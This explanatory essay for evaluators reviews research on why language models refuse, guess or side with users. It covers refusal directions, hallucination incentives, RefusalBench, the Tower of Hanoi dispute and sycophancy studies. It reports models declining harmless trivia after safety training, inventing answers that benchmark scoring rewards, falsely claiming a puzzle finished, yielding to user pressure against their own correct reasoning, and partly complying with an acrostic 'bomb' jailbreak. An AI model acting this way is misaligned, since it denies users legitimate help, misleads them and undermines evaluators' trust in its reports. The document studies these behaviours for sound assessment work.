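| | Trigger removed: still no correct answer | Trigger removed: answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge supplied: answers correctly | Ignorance caused the refusal | Either change is enough, so two weak reasons may have added up, or both edits removed some third cause |
| Knowledge supplied: still declines | Both reasons apply, or neither does | Policy caused the refusal |

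If the model declines the original question 18 times out of 20, declines 17 times with the data sheet, and answers correctly 18 times with the milder wording, policy is the better explanation. In the bottom left cell, the assessor should try the data sheet and the milder wording together. If the model then answers, the refusal had two causes, each sufficient on its own. If it still declines, something else is causing the refusal, perhaps an attached tool like the one that led Flash-Lite to decline.

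The accuracy of the answers matters, because a model that responds to the milder wording with an invented dose lacked the information all along, and its refusal policy hid this. Supplying the data sheet can also give a misleading result, because a user who has one looks more like a vet, which may make the request seem more acceptable. Pasting in a different drug's data sheet shows whether any data sheet is enough to change the reply.

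Sometimes the assessor needs to make the opposite edit, changing the question to one the model cannot know the answer to. Obscure facts are risky for this, because the training data may have included them. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses concepts that don't exist, and finds that models treat them much as they treat rare real ones. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 fabricated species names, with explicit permission to reply "NA". The models invented a classification in 34% of replies overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. Since no model could have knowledge of these species, the differences must come from how well each model detected that it lacked the answer and how readily it reported this.

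A higher refusal rate doesn't show better recognition either. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models that accept images 900 questions about pictures that didn't contain enough evidence to answer them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 35% of the questions. It declined 80% when the researchers kept the same pictures and questions but added an instruction after each question to refuse if the image lacked evidence.

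Their results also show why one matched pair is not enough. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it switched the reply between answering and declining for 14% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the instruction. The average effect even went in opposite directions in different models. An assessor who tries a single pair may be seeing only the model's sensitivity to layout.

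The reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence too. Suresh and colleagues tested an instruction to refuse harmful requests on questions that were all harmless. When the instruction came after the question, Qwen declined 22 of the 900 questions on safety grounds, which it had never done without the instruction. After fine-tuning on example replies, the smallest model declined at least 88% of the questions, but up to 31% of its replies combined refusal language with an attempt to answer, so they were neither refusals nor answers.

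### Shared and separate signals inside a model

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* applies the matching method on a larger scale and looks at what happens inside the model. Its researchers built 213 sets of four prompts. In one set, every prompt asks how to find the phone number for somebody or something:

| | Prompt the model should decline | Matched prompt it should answer |
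|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The character Zane Carter from a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Policy | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The building's management office |

They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had fine-tuned first to decline questions it could not answer and then to decline unsafe requests. They kept a set only if all six models declined both prompts on the left and answered both on the right, which left 213 of the 269 sets. No prompt is both unanswerable and forbidden, so the study doesn't show what happens when both reasons for refusing apply.

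From the differences between refused prompts and their answerable matches, the researchers computed two directions at each layer, d<sub>K</sub> for refusing from ignorance and d<sub>S</sub> for refusing on policy grounds. They compared the two by their cosine:

$$\cos(d_K, d_S) = \frac{d_K \cdot d_S}{\lVert d_K \rVert \, \lVert d_S \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine near 0. Across the six models, the cosines at the layer of closest agreement were 0.70 to 0.79. That layer was between a quarter and half of the way through the network. At a cosine of 0.75, each direction consists of a shared part of length 0.94 and a separate part of length 0.35 (the squares add up to 1). So the two kinds of refusal have most of their direction in common,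 but a real difference remains.

The researchers then trained each probe on one kind of refusal to distinguish refused prompts from their matched answerable ones, and tested it on both kinds. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on ignorance | Accuracy on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Policy | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

A probe trained on policy refusals detects refusals from ignorance about as well as it detects policy refusals. Using it to detect "will not" would therefore produce many false alarms when a model didn't know the answer. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance does little better than chance on policy refusals. The researchers explain that policy refusals depend mostly on what the two kinds of refusal share, whereas refusals from ignorance also depend on whether the question has an answer the model can support.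 The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and appeared again when Qwen3.5-9B was tested on a separate collection of 125 matched examples.

Refusals from ignorance and refusals from policy separate most clearly near the end of the network. The researchers projected the activity at each layer onto the ignorance-specific part of the final layer's direction. The projections for both kinds of refusal stayed near zero through most of the layers and then moved apart. When the researchers translated the final directions into words, the direction shared by both kinds pointed towards "sorry" and "regret" and away from "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds' directions had "presently" at the ignorance end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the policy end.

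#### Whether the directions affect behaviour

Part of the shared direction could represent the difference between an obscure person and a public body, which has nothing to do with refusing. The researchers told the model that wrote the answerable prompts to prefer public institutions and official contact points for both kinds, as the example shows.

The researchers' behavioural tests partly answer this worry. When they added each direction to the models' activity on prompts the models would normally answer, refusals rose greatly in the fine-tuned Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect, so the directions influence refusal, at least in Llama and Qwen. In an illustrative pair of prompts, the reply contained more about missing information when they added the part specific to ignorance, and more about safety when they added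 the part specific to policy.

The fine-tuning results contain behavioural evidence that the two kinds of refusal are connected. Before settling on their final versions, the researchers made some that they had trained only on safety examples, and tested these on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions:

| | Trivia declined, before → after | Trivia correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17% → 32% | 63% → 49% |
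| Qwen | 25% → 40% | 45% → 39% |
| Gemma | 12% → 42% | 68% → 45% |

All three models declined more trivia questions, even though such questions pose no danger. Much of the drop in their trivia scores probably reflects this greater tendency to decline, though someone who compared only the scores might think the models had forgotten facts. Some of the drop may be damage, since the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge also fell.

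#### What "commit, then specify" means for reading a refusal

The researchers propose a "commit-then-specify" account, in which a model commits to refusing through the shared component and later layers specify whether the reason is ignorance or policy. This would explain why the two kinds of refusal look so similar, and it gives an assessor another reason to distrust the opening apology.

Something in the prompt, such as an unfamiliar name or a request for private information, still has to activate the shared component, so it does not follow that the model decides to refuse for no reason and makes one up afterwards. The late layers may mainly determine how the reply expresses the reason. An assessor who wants to find the cause should therefore change the prompt, as in the matching procedure, and treat readings from inside the model as supporting evidence.

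A developer who weakens the shared direction to stop a model from declining harmless requests may also make it invent more answers, although the researchers did not test this. Their models are all small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the filtering left only clear cases, in which every model behaved as intended. An assessor is more likely to need help with borderline requests, long conversations and much larger models, where the two kinds of refusal may be organised differently.

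### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar people. They broke its internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how some features strengthen or suppress others.

The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologised and replied that it had no record of him. The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features switch them off. Batkin's name doesn't switch them off, so the model refuses by default rather than because an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal.

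The researchers tested this by turning up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model stopped declining and named a sport, seemingly at random (chess was one). When they turned those features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes showed signs of uncertainty. But turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

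The model can answer when it should refuse if it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name weakly activated the "known answer" features, but strongly enough to suppress the refusal. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not name one. Turning down the "known answer" features during the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline that one as well.

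A refusal from ignorance is therefore partly a disposition. When the same model was given only the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". It was just as ignorant in both cases, but the habit of declining belongs to the assistant that post-training created. The assistant declines when it fails to recognise the subject, which is only a rough sign of not knowing the answer. The opposite error should also be possible, where a model declines a question it could have answered because the name seemed unfamiliar. An assessor can check for this by asking for a best guess. If the guesses are right far more often than chance, the model had the knowledge.

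Policy refusals can depend on knowledge too. Claude 3.5 Haiku will advertise bleach or ammonia as a cleaning product but declines to advertise the two together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. A model that did not know this would have written the advertisement. In another test, researchers spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model wrote out the word and began to give ingredients before it declined, apparently because it did not recognise the request until its own reply had connected the word with it. Its initial compliance is therefore weak evidence about its willingness to help with weapons.

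### Why models guess

Some models that could say "I don't know" guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train and test models. Part of the explanation is about ability and part is about inclination.

Whether a model can answer a question depends partly on its pretraining. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to have learned the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a base model will invent answers at least about as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Seeing each date more often in training would help, as would having a reference work to consult.

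The part about inclination concerns marking. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Its expected score depends on the marking scheme:

| Marking scheme | Guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 if right, −3 if wrong | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 |

Over 100 such questions, guessing gains 30 points under the first scheme and loses 180 under the second. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, guessing beats declining when p − (1 − p)L is above 0, which means when

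$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, a model maximises its score by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

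Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of the time on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice, compares its own answers and declines if they disagree. For GPT-5, the published scores imply the following results:

| GPT-5 | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
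|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answers | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| With the precaution | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The precaution removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. GPT-5 could therefore recognise many of the questions it would get wrong, but an ordinary request did not prompt it to do so. A benchmark that counts only right answers would still rank the more careful version lower.

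Kalai and colleagues then stated the marking scheme in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, and the other three models also improved. The models declined more often as the stated penalty grew. The penalty is an incentive in Voudouris and colleagues' terms, so guessing is at least partly a propensity. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or judged their chances well but responded too weakly to the penalty, and the scores fit both explanations.

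### Knowing when to refuse as a skill

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) treats knowing when to decline as a capability. It tests systems that answer questions from documents they are given. The researchers started with questions that leading models could answer, then altered the question or the document so that, for instance, a crucial fact was missing or two figures contradicted each other. They used 176 kinds of alteration at three levels of severity. A competent model should still answer at the lowest level and decline at the other two. Because the models could answer the original questions, their failures reflect the alterations rather than the difficulty of the questions.

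A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right category of reason. On questions with a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined correctly 73.0% of the time. On questions with several documents, it did so 36.1% of the time, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish detecting that something is wrong from identifying what it is. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have declined, which would have ranked it near the top on a test with only unanswerable questions. But it also declined over 60% of the questions it should have answered, so much of its apparent skill at detection was a general tendency to decline.

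This seems to conflict with the argument about marking, which suggests that models would behave much better if the incentives changed. The difference is partly in what the tests require. RefusalBench told every model to answer or give a refusal code, so the models had permission to decline and a list of reasons. Failures under those conditions are better evidence of limited skill. A factual question, such as someone's birthday, mostly requires the model to judge its own memory, whereas spotting a contradiction between two reports requires careful reading.

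Yet some of the findings look more like evidence of a disposition. Neither larger models nor those with more room to reason were better at declining, but the method of post-training made a difference. Muhamed and colleagues call selective refusal "trainable" and "alignment-sensitive". The most plausible reading is that it combines a skill in detecting problems with a threshold for acting on them, and that post-training can change both. To measure them separately, an assessor has to report how often the model declines unanswerable questions and answerable ones. A change of threshold moves both rates in the same direction, while better detection widens the gap between them. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems.

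### Puzzles too long to write out

A model can also decline by giving up on a long task without saying so, which is different from deliberately scoring low on a test. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether models had given up this way in a well-known experiment at Apple.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them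 an explicit procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a limit in their reasoning.

Critics replied that the experiment had tested willingness to write out long lists. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models were asked for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disk puzzle. They succeeded with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) sets out the critics' explanation that models had failed earlier because they anticipated that the full list would not fit and abandoned the attempt, which would make the missing moves a kind of refusal.

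Some arithmetic shows where each side has the better case. The last column assumes that a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 504 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | Almost none |

With 15 disks, a model has about two tokens for each move, too few to name a disk and two pegs, so a failure at that size is not evidence about reasoning. With 10 disks, a shortage of tokens can't explain a failure, although a model might still give up early. The last column shows that accuracy could also collapse even if the model doesn't give up, because tiny errors accumulate over a long list of moves. But accumulating errors would not explain why the models wrote out less of their working on larger puzzles,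 which remains the best evidence for the critics' view.

The program is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. A model can reproduce it without being able to keep track of a thousand moves. Writing the program and carrying it out are different capabilities, and the two sides disagreed partly about which should count as solving the puzzle.

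Later tests provide evidence of real failures. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript in which Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, attempts the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks and loses track after 22 correct moves. It places disk 5 on disk 3, continues with invalid moves and announces at move 63 that it has finished, although the puzzle needs at least 127. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with some of the models Apple had used and found that token limits were not the main constraint. That counts against the claim that the models failed because their lists of moves did not fit within the token limit, but a model could still give up on a list that does fit.

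The matching procedure can separate the remaining explanations. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* requests the solution in steps to keep each reply short. If a model can continue correctly from any position partway through a ten-disk puzzle, it can make the moves, and it fails on the full list because of the list's length. The assessor can then request the full list again, adding that a partial list will receive no credit. This makes giving up less attractive without making the moves easier, so if the model now completes the list, it could have done so before but declined.

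## Judging whether agreement with the user is skill, inclination or reasonable updating

A model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model changes its answer to "poet". In another conversation, the model attributes a violin concerto by Max Bruch to Tchaikovsky, then corrects itself after the user pastes in a reference note about the piece. A count of changed answers would include both cases, but Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, call the first change unsupported yielding and the second rational updating.

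Sycophancy means siding with or flattering the user beyond what the evidence supports. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for applying the label: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a claim to expertise; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply less sound, for instance because the model drops a correction it should have made. A reply that meets only the first two conditions may be appropriate updating. The third condition is the hardest to apply, because the assessor must judge how much the user's word should have counted.

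### Four parts of an answer that follows the user

Whether a model ends up siding with a mistaken user depends on four things, and three of them are abilities.

| Part | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the answer | Ability | Ask the question repeatedly with no opinion in the prompt |
| Detecting the user's view | Ability | Ask the model which answer the user favours |
| Judging how reliable the user is | Ability | State the user's record and see whether the reply changes |
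| Weighing agreement against accuracy | Inclination | Keep the claim and its support fixed, and change who makes it or who will see the reply |

Weakness in one of these abilities can look like sycophancy or hide it. A model that can't answer a question has little basis for rejecting a user's suggestion. If a model can't infer what the user thinks, it can't side with the user, so a low rate of agreement doesn't always show independence.

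A model may need knowledge to detect a user's view. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced "I believe the answer is Hydrogen" with an opinion that described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. The models still switched to the answer described on some questions. Following the hydrogen cue requires some knowledge of chemistry as well as a tendency to agree.

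### How far a user's claim should move a model

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a user's word should count. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 80% sure of A, and the user says B. If the user is right about such questions with probability r, the model's confidence in A should become

$$P(A \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.8\,(1-r)}{0.8\,(1-r) + 0.2\,r}$$

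For a user who is right 60% of the time, this is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. For one who is right 90% of the time, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%.

| How often the user is right | Confidence in A after the user says B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | A |
| 60% | 73% | A |
| 80% | 50% | Either |
| 90% | 31% | B |

The model should switch to the user's answer only if the user's chance of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. This threshold stays the same with more than two options, as long as the model's remaining doubt and the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the other answers. But the user's claim is stronger evidence when there are more options, because a mistaken user could have named any of several wrong answers. With four options, disagreement from a user who is right 60% of the time should lower the model's confidence in its answer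 to 65%, compared with 73% when there are two.

A user who asks "Are you sure?" offers no alternative answer, but the question can still be weak evidence that the model is wrong. If users ask it after half of a model's wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones, the model's confidence in an answer should fall from 80% to 67% when a user asks. The model should still keep its answer, and its confidence should hardly change if the same user repeats the question.

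Now suppose that the user is right 60% of the time and the model switches to B. The model may have overestimated the user's reliability at, say, 90%. B would then be a sensible answer given that estimate, and the fault would lie in the model's ability to estimate reliability. Or it may have estimated correctly, stayed 73% confident in A and said B anyway because training had rewarded agreement. The transcript is the same in both cases, but an assessor can try to separate them by telling the model that this user has been right on 60% of similar questions. A model that had overestimated the user should go back to A, while one with a strong inclination to agree should still say B.

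*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy against Bayes' rule and finds that some models update too little when they receive evidence. For these models, a pull towards the user can bring the stated probability closer to the correct one for the wrong reason. A reply that matches Bayes' rule in one condition is therefore only weak evidence that the model updates well.

### A procedure for separating the parts

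The assessor can work through the parts in order:

1. Ask each question many times with no opinion in the prompt. Record how often the model gives each answer and whether its usual answer is right.
2. Add the user's claim that some other answer is correct, and count the changes.
3. Keep the claim and change its source from the user to a stranger, a professor or a textbook. Then keep the source and change its stated record.
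4. Repeat the test on questions the model gets wrong, with claims and evidence that favour the right answer.
5. Keep the prompt otherwise the same and change who will see the reply.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by an incorrect statement from the user such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. But this rate includes questions that the models could not have answered correctly without the statement either. A model that guesses among four options will pick the user's answer a quarter of the time even if it ignores the user.

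Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how settled each answer was before the user objected. They asked six models every question 100 times (and GPT-5.4 50 times) and calculated the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

where p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. One that chooses A in 80% of runs and B in the other 20% has an entropy of 0.72. The researchers then had the model choose again, suggested a wrong answer and asked it to stick or switch.

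| Model and subject | Switched when earlier answers were all the same | Switched when earlier answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, medical diagnosis | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |

On economics questions, Llama was about eleven times as likely to give way when its earlier answers had varied. It probably lacked knowledge in those cases, and training it to stand firm would make it defend guesses. But those cases made up only about 4% of the economics questions and about a third of the times it gave way. The other two thirds came from questions Llama had answered the same way every time. Qwen gave way on about half of the diagnoses even when it had given the same answer 100 times.

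Guo and colleagues call it pure sycophancy when a model switches at zero entropy, meaning that it had given the same answer in every run. That may be too strong, because a model can be consistently wrong. A model with a 3% chance of answering differently would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs, so identical answers suggest a very settled choice. But if the model's settled choices are right only 70% of the time, it has reason to consider the answer of a user who is right 80% of the time. The assessor can check this by calculating the model's accuracy on the questions it answers consistently.

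### Whether the speaker's reliability makes a difference

Studies of the third step seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves as beginner, intermediate or expert before giving their opinion. For any one model, the user's level changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4%. The models' internal activity was also nearly the same for all three kinds of user. The researchers concluded that the models respond to the user's opinion regardless of the user's stated expertise.

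In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added hints to questions from the US medical licensing exam that a person of a certain rank thought a wrong answer was correct. Without a hint, the models were right roughly 60% of the time. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The drop was smaller at each lower rank, and the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

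Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. Joswin and colleagues point out that they put the hint after the question, whereas Wang and colleagues put the opinion before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) confirms that position matters. All five models it tested deferred more often, by up to 9.9 percentage points, when the same authority's claim came at the end of the prompt rather than the start. This effect is enough to distort a comparison of overall rates between studies, but it doesn't explain why rank mattered in one study and not the other, since each study used the same position for every rank.

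The studies also differed in that one had users describe themselves, while the other attributed an opinion to somebody else whose medical rank bore directly on a medical question. Someone who reads "I am a professor" from an unknown user has some reason to doubt it, though probably not to ignore it altogether. Newer and larger models seem to take such cues into account. Guo and colleagues found that their seven models gave way more often to users who seemed more expert, whether or not the models were certain. An experiment that varied rank, position and speaker on the same questions would show which of these differences matters.

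*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares the widest range of sources. It tested two models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions the models had answered correctly. For each question, every prompt contained a sentence supporting the same plausible wrong answer, and only the source of that sentence changed. The models followed experts, textbooks and several agreeing sources far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated record rose from 20% to 50% to 90% correct.

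So these models have at least some ability to judge reliability, but they don't always use it well. The most persuasive source was a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. A user who said a tool had returned that answer was nearly as persuasive to most of the models, although anyone can make that claim. It is also unclear how many of the switches were excessive, because the researchers recorded whether the model's answer was right but not how confident it was. By Bayes' rule, a model should follow a source with a 50% record if its own confidence is below about 50%.

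### Whether agreement is an attempt to please

If sycophancy were only a matter of weighing evidence, a claim from an ordinary user would count as much as the same claim from an ordinary stranger. It counts for more. Wang and colleagues found that the models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average. *BASIL* reports a stronger shift towards the user's belief than towards a third party's, and Shapira and colleagues found the same in most recent models they tested. (*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that the claimed holder of a belief can matter more than its content, whether that holder is a human expert, a friend or another model.)

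Other results are hard to explain by a wish to please. Ma and colleagues gave models a note that supported the right answer. The models corrected fewer of their mistakes when the user presented the note as a personal opinion. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers after "Here is a reference note" and 53.9% after "I think" followed by the same text. For Gemma-3-4B the rates were 59.8% and 44.7%. A model mainly inclined to agree with the user should have corrected more mistakes after "I think". Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user favoured one wrong answer and another source, such as a professor, favoured a different one. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

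Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the audience mattered. In one version of the prompt, the model's answer would go to the user, who could respond. In the other, only a private grader would see it. Both versions stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. In a separate test, they had the models choose between an option that earned points only if the user received the reply and one that earned a fixed amount either way, so the better option depended on the audience.

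This is good evidence against one kind of inclination, in which the model agrees only when the user is watching. It is much weaker evidence against a habit, because training may have made the model more likely to repeat whatever a user asserts, no matter who reads the reply. The statement that only correctness counted could also have weakened any pull towards approval in both versions. Shapira and colleagues accept that they can't establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says, a limit that applies whenever goals are inferred from behaviour.

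### What researchers find inside the models

Chen and colleagues looked for where a user's opinion starts to affect a model's computation. They ran the model on a question with and without a wrong opinion, copied internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and recorded which layers restored the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect at around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. Detecting the user's view and producing an answer are therefore partly separate steps in the network as well as in the table of parts.

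A small set of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, carried the user's opinion. When the researchers switched these heads off, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy on questions without an opinion barely changed. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user described the answer instead of naming it, and eight stayed the same when the user gave the opinion in a second message. When the user asked "Are you sure?", only four stayed the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. A fix for one form of pressure, a stated opinion or a challenge, may therefore do little about the other.

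The opinions in these experiments were always wrong and came from a user with no stated record of accuracy. The results therefore don't conflict with the finding that models respond to reliability. They also don't show that switching off the heads is safe, since the same heads might carry a user's correct suggestion.

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained probes to read the correct option from the model's activity when there was no hint. On questions where the hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the activity had come to represent the suggested answer instead. But one of their examples suggests that the knowledge survives elsewhere. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma-2-9B wrote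 out the correct reasoning, including that bicarbonate in the urine would be low, and then chose the physician's option, in which it was high. The correct answer seems to have been overridden rather than erased. The model could still work it out but failed to give it, which is a reason to test honesty separately from accuracy.

Other results seem to show that sycophancy separates cleanly from proper agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used sums and simple facts that the models knew. They computed one direction for agreeing with a user's false claim, one for agreeing with a true claim and one for praising the user. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose again in the last layers. The praise direction stayed nearly unrelated to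 both.

The researchers then pushed the model's activity along each direction. Pushing along the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where pushing along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

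Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found a cosine of around 0.6 between the directions for yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. The two studies compare different pairs. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment, genuine agreement means that the user said something true that was already part of the model's knowledge, such as that 18 − 12 is 6, so the model does not change its answer. Their result shows that a model's activity differs depending on whether the claim it agrees with matches or contradicts its knowledge. Ma and colleagues compare two ways of changing an answer, and these could share machinery even if the two kinds of agreement do not.

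Even with a cosine of 0.6, the two directions could still be separated, since the unshared part of each (0.8) is longer than the shared part (0.6). The researchers also computed both directions by comparing activity after a second message with activity when there was none, so some of the shared part may reflect receiving any second message rather than changing one's mind.

### Reducing sycophancy without making a model stubborn

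The overlap matters because a developer who trains a model to resist pressure may also train it to resist correction. Ma and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure. Others rewarded correcting a wrong answer when the user supplied evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points were:

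| Questions | Trained on pressure only: yielding | Trained on pressure only: updating | Trained on both: yielding | Trained on both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

A good result is negative for yielding and positive for updating. Training on pressure alone made the model yield less on all four sets. On the claim-checking questions, however, it also made the model reject most of the corrections it would previously have accepted. Before training, the model had accepted around 80% of corrections in a separate sample. A developer who measured only yielding would have missed this loss and counted the training as a success.

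Training on both kinds of example did better. With Llama-3.1-8B, it improved both behaviours on three of the four question sets. Across four models and four question sets, it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Three of those failures were with Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17.1% of the time before this training and had less room to improve. So the trade-off is common, but the results do not suggest it is unavoidable.

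Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern without training the models. When they added an instruction against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, the models followed both the user and reliable sources less often. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the recent commercial models). The same pattern appears when different models are compared. On half of the questions in this test, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion that followed was correct.

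| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

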